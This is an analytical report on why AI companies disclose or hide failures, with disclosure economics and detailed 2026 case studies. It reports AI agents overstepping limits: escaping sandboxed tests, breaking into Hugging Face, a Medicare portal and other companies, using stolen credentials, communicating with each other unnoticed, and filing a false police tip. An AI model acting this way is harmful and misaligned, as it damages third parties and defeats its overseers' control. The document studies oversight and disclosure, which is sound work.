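# Why AI companies report their failures or stay silent, and what outside monitoring needs from them

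## Why a company might report an AI failure or keep quiet

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling people outside an AI company about harmful failures of its systems. The recipient may be a government agency, the people affected, other developers or the general public. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and drug makers have reported failures under established systems for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine such industries in the United States for lessons that might apply to AI, where incident reporting began later. The conference version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2026) identified only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since adopted mandates. Where no mandate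 applies, the company usually decides what to disclose, and its decision depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose.

### Incidents, near misses and reports

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

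Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether a near miss counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, and the EU's legal category of "serious incident" mostly does too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from submitted reports, accepts both actual harm and "near harm", as do Wei and Heim. AIAAIC, another public repository, accepts only an event that "becomes public", so its definition excludes any failure that a developer manages to hide.

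Near misses matter because there are probably many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. It is unclear whether AI failures follow similar proportions. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, so there are no data to check this.

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to report defined incidents to a named authority, usually within a set time. Voluntary disclosure means telling the public, a government or an affected party when no law requires it. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, add citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they notice. They think each is inadequate alone; American healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data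 that analysts could not compare. External monitoring is the wider activity of tracking or checking AI failures from outside the company, including by regulators, auditors, researchers, databases and newspapers.

### Who sees a failure first

The company that runs a model has the logs, which can record what users asked, what the model answered, what an AI agent did and which permissions it had at the time. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks: fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of the logs for patterns the faster checks miss.

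People outside the company see only part of an AI failure. A user sees one conversation. A fraud victim may see a convincing message and never learn that a model wrote it. A business that builds its product on another company's model sees its own customers' problems but not the same problems at other businesses. The company that runs the model also misses some failures, particularly when the harm is diffuse or happens offline. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

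Companies hear about many of the problems people notice. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. Most AI developers are currently both manufacturer and service provider, so complaints tend to reach the organisation with the most to lose by passing them on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It listed safety practices, testing before release and effects after release among the subjects on which outsiders lack information.

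### What disclosure costs, and who benefits

The most obvious risk of reporting a failure is legal, because a written account can become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt a regulator's investigation. Wei and Heim report that both individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if litigants could not obtain them through the courts. The survey measured intentions, and those of individuals rather than firms, but the result fits the general pattern.

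A company that reports a failure may lose customers and reveal something to rivals. A useful report may have to describe the model, its training data or its safeguards, which developers have been reluctant to share even when nothing has gone wrong. If the failure is a security hole, the same details may help an attacker.

The benefits of reporting an AI failure go mostly to others. Other developers can check their own systems for the same fault, insurers can estimate risks, regulators can notice a pattern, and users can protect themselves. The company already knows what happened and can often repair the fault without telling anyone. By reporting, it may earn some credit for candour, get its own version out first, or receive outside help with the diagnosis, but these gains are uncertain and arrive later than the lawsuits. A study by Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim cite, found that complaints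 about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where the law made companies report cybersecurity incidents to a state's attorney general. This may be because companies became more careful. Consumers got most of that benefit, although the reporting companies bore the cost.

### Why silence ought to give a company away

One argument is that a company's reasons for keeping quiet should matter little, because outsiders will assume the worst if it does. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the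 buyer concludes that a blank box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told them, the seller does best by stating the true number. This holds even for a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the evidence and r(x) for what the salesman chooses to report. He could always show everything, so his chosen report must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full evidence would:

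E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides of the inequality average to E[θ]. If one side were ever strictly larger, the averages would differ, so the two sides must be equal and the salesman gains nothing by concealing information. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

In theory, AI developers would disclose their failures voluntarily through a process economists call unravelling. A developer with no serious failures would say so. A developer with one small failure would then admit it, so that nobody assumes something worse. The same reasoning would apply to developers with progressively worse records, until only the worst offender had nothing to gain by disclosing. If this worked, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add little.

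The argument needs strong assumptions, which both authors acknowledged. Disclosure must cost nothing, and outsiders must be able to verify what the company tells them. They must also know that it has something to tell. Milgrom wrote that in his model "the buyer can detect when the seller is concealing information". He also showed that if the buyer can take in only some of the evidence, the salesman reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest.

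Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs alone are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and labelling a box costs the seller the price of 10 apples. A seller with 20 apples gets the price of 10 after paying for the label. If everybody with fewer than 20 leaves the box blank, blank boxes hold 10 apples on average and sell for that price, so the seller with 20 is indifferent and those with fewer stay silent. If the label costs twice as much, the cut-off doubles to 40. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) restates Verrecchia's general result that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold that news must pass before a company releases it. A blank box is still bad news on average, but it no longer means an empty box, so the worst sellers get more than their apples are worth.

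Silence is also harder to interpret when outsiders do not know whether the company has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors could not use, and this uncertainty became the best-known answer. If labels in the apple example are free again but half of all sellers have never counted, buyers cannot tell these sellers from the ones who counted and disliked the result. By the same kind of calculation, any seller who has counted fewer than about 41 apples does better by staying silent. If buyers believe that nine sellers in ten have counted, the cut-off falls to about 24. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a version closer to a safety test, in which the test sometimes produces no clear result and a seller with a bad result keeps quiet and passes for one with an inconclusive result.

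AI developers are in much the same position. An outsider who hears nothing from a developer cannot tell whether its systems had no problems, its monitors missed them, or it found them and kept quiet. Outside monitoring can reduce this uncertainty. In a later model, Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information. In Jung and Kwon's model (1988), from *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, a company may release information it had withheld after investors learn bad news on their own, to show that matters are not as bad as they fear. All of this assumes an alert audience. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* argues that pressure to disclose weakens if investors interpret silence too favorably.

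### A worked example

Suppose a company has found a failure that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the failure, it loses D = 10. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the failure with probability q, and the company then loses L = 30 in total, including any extra penalty and distrust caused by the concealment. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores anything outsiders infer from silence alone.

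Suppose reporting a failure costs the company D, and staying silent costs it L if the failure comes out anyway, which has probability q. The expected cost of silence is q × L, so silence costs the company less than reporting when q × L < D. If D is a third of L, this is true whenever q is below 1/3. Even if the report would also save other companies and the public 50, the comparison would stay the same, because the company would receive none of that saving.

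Now let q = 0.1. Silence costs 3 on average and reporting costs 10. The two become equal if a penalty raises L to 100, if a safe harbour (a promise to punish a reported failure less or not at all) lowers D to 3, or if monitoring raises q to 1/3. Smaller changes can also be combined. With L at 50 and D at 5, the company is again indifferent, and any further change in the same direction favours reporting.

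A legislature can raise penalties by amending a statute, while tripling the rate of discovery takes inspectors and access. But larger penalties also give companies more reason to hide failures well. If better hiding cuts q, the chance of discovery, to 0.05, L has to reach 200. Safe harbours are limited because a regulator can waive only its own penalties. If fines account for 4 of the 10 in D, the cost of disclosure, and lawsuits and lost customers for the other 6, a complete waiver leaves D at 6, still twice the expected cost of silence.

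Near misses are the hardest case for penalties. They have no victim to complain, so q may be 0.01, and L would then have to be 1,000. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, and this arithmetic supports that view.

### When it pays not to look

The analysis so far assumes that the company already knows about the failure, but a company also chooses how hard to look for failures. Suppose the law punishes only knowing concealment. If the failure is discovered, a company that knew and hid it loses 100, while a company that never looked loses 30. When the probability of discovery, q, is 0.1, a company that knows about the failure expects to lose 10 whether it reports or hides it. A company that doesn't know expects to lose only 0.1 × 30 = 3, and it also saves the expense of looking. The penalty that makes a company willing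 to report a known failure therefore also gives it a reason not to look for failures.

Companies have some reason to look for faults, because faults drive away customers and one repaired early may never hurt anyone. The temptation not to look is probably greatest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. The nearest evidence in Wei and Heim is that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, which makes their eventual reports less useful. When some developers don't look for faults, this also helps companies that have found them, because their silence is more easily mistaken for ignorance.

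One remedy is to penalise companies that don't look for failures, through a duty to monitor or liability for what they should have known. If the ignorant company also stands to lose 100, its expected cost rises to 10 and its only remaining advantage is the money it saves on monitoring. Lowering D to 3 also removes most of the advantage. Neither remedy is simple to apply, because somebody has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

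### The choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim's framework divides a reporting system into seven choices. The table lists the options for each choice and how they would likely affect a company's calculation of whether to report. These effects are inferred from the example above and are not part of the framework.

| Choice | Options | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning calls for a low D; accountability tends to raise L |
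| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Reports from people other than the company raise q |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A narrow scope leaves some failures outside the duty |
| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Before harm occurs, q is usually low |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | A mandate with penalties raises L |
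| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Protecting the reporter's identity lowers D |
| What follows | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Publicity and enforcement raise D for those who report |

A hazard, in this scheme, is a flaw in the system itself, and a situation arises when the flaw meets the outside world.

Definitions need particular care because companies use the gaps in them. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches. A reporting threshold that is too low gives the recipient too many reports of little use.

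The choice of who receives reports also involves trade-offs. Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator, because it can compel and punish, but a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work. An agency without enforcement powers can more easily win the trust of those who report, but it has more difficulty holding anyone to account. Anonymity protects whoever makes the report but can make a follow-up investigation impossible.

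Wei and Heim put the policy goal first among the seven and note that few systems serve both learning and accountability in practice. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an office that may fine it for them. They suggest that governments that want both may have to build separate systems, such as a protected channel for voluntary reports and another for citizens' complaints that can lead to an audit.

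## How the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack another company, and it took about a week to discover the break-in. Both companies have since published dated accounts that show fairly precisely who knew what at each stage and why they told anyone else.

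### Warnings inside OpenAI

The earliest warning that OpenAI describes in its technical report of 26 August came in late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, and tests resumed on 7 July.

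OpenAI reports telling only one outsider at this stage, JFrog, which makes the software on that server. OpenAI sent JFrog details of a security flaw on 6 July. No law or victim prompted this, but such notices are routine in the software industry, and OpenAI needed the flaw fixed.

Hugging Face apparently heard nothing, although on 26 May agents in unrelated OpenAI research had used the exposed login tokens of several Hugging Face users to create material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July break-in, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about the tokens at the time.

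OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another, though the other team had seen signs of it in May. Because knowledge was scattered within OpenAI, a legal duty that begins when "the company" becomes aware of an incident would have been hard to apply. The worked example in the previous section left out this difficulty by treating a company as a single decision-maker that either knows about a failure or doesn't.

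### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the break-in, which co-founder Thomas Wolf dated to 11 to 13 July in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company did not know which model powered the agent. It also wrote that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, which according to Reuters meant the FBI. It gave no legal reason for going public, but it had a practical reason, since it wanted its users to replace their access tokens.

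OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to a second, apparently separate problem. The files they recovered included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because the intruder in its systems had taken them. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server. At that point, by OpenAI's account, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

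Two people gave Reuters an earlier date, saying that OpenAI realised its role on 16 July, after Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If they are right, OpenAI knew for four days before it told Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two companies have published. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, carried out an independent inquiry, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The inquiry therefore did not cover the days when OpenAI learned what had happened and decided what to say.

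### The first statement and its corrections

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July in a statement titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). The title did not mention that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The text was franker, naming one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledging that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters corrected that impression on 24 July, citing people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

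Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were by then demanding details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on the subject. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who had praised OpenAI's cooperation four days earlier, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. His request included the agents' own records. The company running the agents holds a fuller record of such an attack than the target, which sees only what its own systems captured, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either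 request when eWeek wrote.

On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, a contrast noted by Fortune (2026). In them, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners. One of the other victims also became public that day, when the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told Reuters, and confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026), that the agents had hacked one of its customers.

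In the same update, OpenAI corrected its description of the second model involved, which its first statement had called a "pre-release model". OpenAI now described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This mattered commercially because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for the quick rollout of the company's latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) identified that model as the one that had attacked Hugging Face. The correction fits Jung and Kwon's model, in which companies release more information once bad news is out.

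The correction was also limited to Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, had taken part in the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The two statements are consistent, but an official deciding whether to approve Astra would probably have wanted to know both.

On 5 August OpenAI staff gave a talk that had been added late to the programme of Black Hat, a security conference. They revealed that the incident had begun in May and that the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems before reaching Hugging Face. No law required the talk. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to the company two days earlier, but it is unclear whether their letter had any influence.

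### What the technical report added

The report of 26 August was the first public account of the late-May observation and of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. It included a table of events timed to the minute. OpenAI reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI also disclosed that its training had in some cases rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the incident, and it conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

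Forlini listed several omissions. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and did not answer Fortune's question about it. The report had no code, whereas Hugging Face's timeline had included lines of code and other evidence from its systems. Forlini also noted that the report left out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat, although OpenAI quoted several such messages in the accompanying post.

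OpenAI confined the report to technical lessons, which is a more serious gap for understanding how companies handle failures. It did not explain why the people in charge in July had not learned what one team saw in May, and said only that it was still reviewing its processes. It promised a new protocol that would settle who makes certain decisions, including those on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it set no deadline for these notices and did not commit to informing the public.

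### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked. OpenAI published a statement, two updates and a long report, and gave a conference talk, although California later found that its law had not required a report. Much of what OpenAI disclosed was unflattering, and outsiders could hardly have learned some of it any other way. Its call to Hugging Face on 20 July also counts in its favour. By its own account, OpenAI asked for the credentials to be replaced before it knew that its agents were behind the break-in, and both companies found out through that conversation.

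But by then OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had told the public and the FBI about the attack, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. It had not yet connected the attack to OpenAI. On 20 July, according to Fortune (2026), it still believed it had caught the attack before the "initiating humans" became involved. Once the two security teams shared their findings, Hugging Face knew as much as OpenAI about who was responsible. In the terms of the worked example, q (the chance of discovery) was close to 1, so reporting was the better choice as long as being caught in a cover-up would have hurt OpenAI more than reporting.

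The time OpenAI took to disclose each fact points the same way.

| Fact | OpenAI staff knew | The public learned | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Agents had gained control of an internal OpenAI server | 5 July | 5 August | OpenAI employees, or investigators with a subpoena |
| On-call staff let a suspicious test continue | 27 June | 26 August | The same |
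| A team saw agents using the internet without permission | Late May | 26 August | The same |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the break-in was the most urgent of the four events and the company needed time to reconstruct the rest. Still, when Hugging Face published its post, OpenAI staff had known of the three earlier events for between eleven days and about seven weeks. The only outsider the company had told was JFrog, which it had notified about a software flaw. The public probably wouldn't have heard of any of these events if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion.

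A later case supports this. OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

Most likely, Hugging Face's discovery forced the admission and OpenAI then chose how much detail to add. But OpenAI made that choice while rivals, journalists and state officials were asking questions and while it was seeking approval for a new model. Delangue evidently did not want to rely on such choices in future. In an interview on 2 August, he called for a legal duty to disclose AI-driven cyberattacks, as Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reported.

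### What openness cost OpenAI

In the letter of 3 August, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), signatories from Alabama to Utah told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, protect whistleblowers and stop this type of cybersecurity test until it could show that it could run one safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a request by the House Committee on Homeland Security for a briefing. OpenAI also faced an investigation by the EU's AI Office.

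Most of this resulted from the incident itself, not from OpenAI's openness about it. The attorneys general took their most damaging allegations, about ignored warnings and disconnected monitoring systems, from Reuters' anonymous sources. But some of it did result from what OpenAI volunteered. Three of the sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cite OpenAI's own statement. One repeats the wording of the 28 July update about accounts on other services and demands all materials on every such case. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose that information, and Alabama used it to demand more within four weeks.

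The commercial damage looks small so far. OpenAI was still delaying Astra on 26 August while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, but had released it by 3 September. Going public first did Hugging Face no obvious harm either. *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reported in the same week as Astra's release that the chipmaker Nvidia would buy the company for $13 billion.

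The legal consequences are harder to estimate, because the subpoena covers much more than the break-in. It rests on Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* noted that two of the requests cover every other occasion on which an OpenAI model used credentials on a public service or entered a system without authorisation. Another orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing. Alabama may simply want witnesses, and three weeks earlier its attorney general had signed the letter asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But employees may put fewer complaints in writing if they expect to be named in a state's investigation file. Wei and Heim similarly found that firms may keep less documentation if they fear litigation.

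## Incidents that companies reported weeks or months late

Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and announced it within days. Most of the other organisations that AI agents are known to have entered or misled in 2026 apparently noticed nothing until an AI company told them, often months later. For part of that time the AI company did not know either, though critics tended to call the whole period a delay in reporting.

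Joseph Hoefer draws a similar distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), counting at least three clocks running in such cases. The table uses four dates. Each figure in brackets is the time since the last known date to its left.

| Incident | It happened | The company detected it | The affected party heard | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
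| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (at least 29 days) | 23 September (13 days) |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July (7 to 13 weeks) | Unknown | 18 September (about 7 weeks) |
| Meta: one company | Unknown | Probably late July | Unknown | August |
| Anthropic: three cybersecurity-test incidents | From April | 24 July (up to 114 days) | 27 July (3 days), except one organisation it had not yet reached | 30 July (3 days) |
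| Anthropic: a fourth such incident | January | August (6 to 8 months) | Unknown | 9 September (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | Late September (about 10 weeks) | 7 October (1 to 2 weeks) | 9 October (2 days) |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unknown | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | October | Unknown | Unknown | 13 November (2 to 6 weeks) |

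### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

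OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

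On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw. The flaw had therefore apparently gone unfixed for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to complete its internal investigation first. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Waiting can prevent false alarms. A search through billions of runs probably turns up many events that only look like break-ins, and a government that receives a string of false alarms may stop reading them. But an early warning to Services Australia needed to include only which server was open and how the agent had got in. OpenAI had given Hugging Face a similarly early warning about stolen credentials in July.

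OpenAI was publicly disclosing other failures at the time. When it published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, it had known of the Medicare breach for at least two weeks but had not yet told Australia. By 3 September it had released GPT-6 Astra. No published evidence shows that the launch affected the timing of the email, though a company about to release a model has an obvious reason to avoid a dispute with a foreign government.

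Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, first made the breach public on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The government was responsible for much of this last delay. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

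OpenAI apologised within a week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it "should have handled our response better". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman did not attend, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

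Much of the anger was about the delay. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) included a summary saying that OpenAI had "waited nearly three months to disclose the breach". According to the dates in the documents, OpenAI had known about the breach for about one month when it wrote to Services Australia. For most of the time before it wrote, it had not yet found the breach in its own records. Albanese softened after the apology, telling reporters that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

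### How one disclosure led to others

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began on 23 July, checking whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It went through 141,006 test runs and had identified three break-ins by 24 July.

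All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of its fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks that its invented names do not belong to anyone, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped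 when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before the incidents were detected. The records of the earliest incident had been available since April, and one day of searching was enough to find it.

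Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's in July. No victim had raised an alarm, so q (the chance of discovery in the worked example) was low before Anthropic started making calls. Disclosing early still gave Anthropic more control over how its incidents were compared with OpenAI's than it would have had if a newspaper had found the story first. Its post listed the differences, including that Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review and that its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw.

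Anthropic also urged other developers to run similar searches. The dates fit at least two explanations for why companies looked, or at least talked, after 21 July. One is that they now knew what to search for. The other is that their incentives had changed. An admission attracts less attention when a competitor has just made a worse one, which lowers D (the harm to a company from reporting), and q rises once journalists and officials are asking every developer the same question.

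Some companies did not need to search for incidents because Irregular told them. A spokesperson said that Irregular had notified all the relevant AI developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic says Irregular did not know of the misconfiguration until Anthropic found it. Google therefore seems to have learned what its model had done because Anthropic, a competitor, searched its own logs. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and said it involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated attack.

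Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records, which the company found in August while compiling material for METR, the research group that was to review the incidents. SecurityWeek reported that the batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic might not have found the January case without the outside review, even though METR had not yet examined anything.

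### Google's seven weeks of silence

Gemini, Google's main AI model, had broken into three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had stopped each time it found it was inside a real company. She also said Google had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

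The Wall Street Journal first reported on 18 September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three other companies, about seven weeks after Google learned of the hacks. Fischer and Presta write that Google disclosed them only when the newspaper asked for comment. Google had judged that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

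That judgement is easier to defend than OpenAI's month of silence towards Australia. Google says the affected companies were aware, and Fischer and Presta agree that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report this kind of event. Irregular had already warned the other developers. The information Google withheld was mainly useful to people trying to judge how common such break-ins were. From August until 18 September, those people knew of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and could reasonably have taken Google's silence to mean that its models had behaved better.

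The theory of unravelling predicts a pressure to disclose that Google evidently did not feel. Dye's explanation seems to apply, since outsiders could not know whether Google had anything to disclose.

### The police tip and the visa forms

Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity tests, but its models also caused trouble during more ordinary work. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site for information on unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might know something about one of them. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the department.

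*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. It told the police one to two weeks after noticing, which was faster than OpenAI was with Australia but slower than the three days Anthropic took in July.

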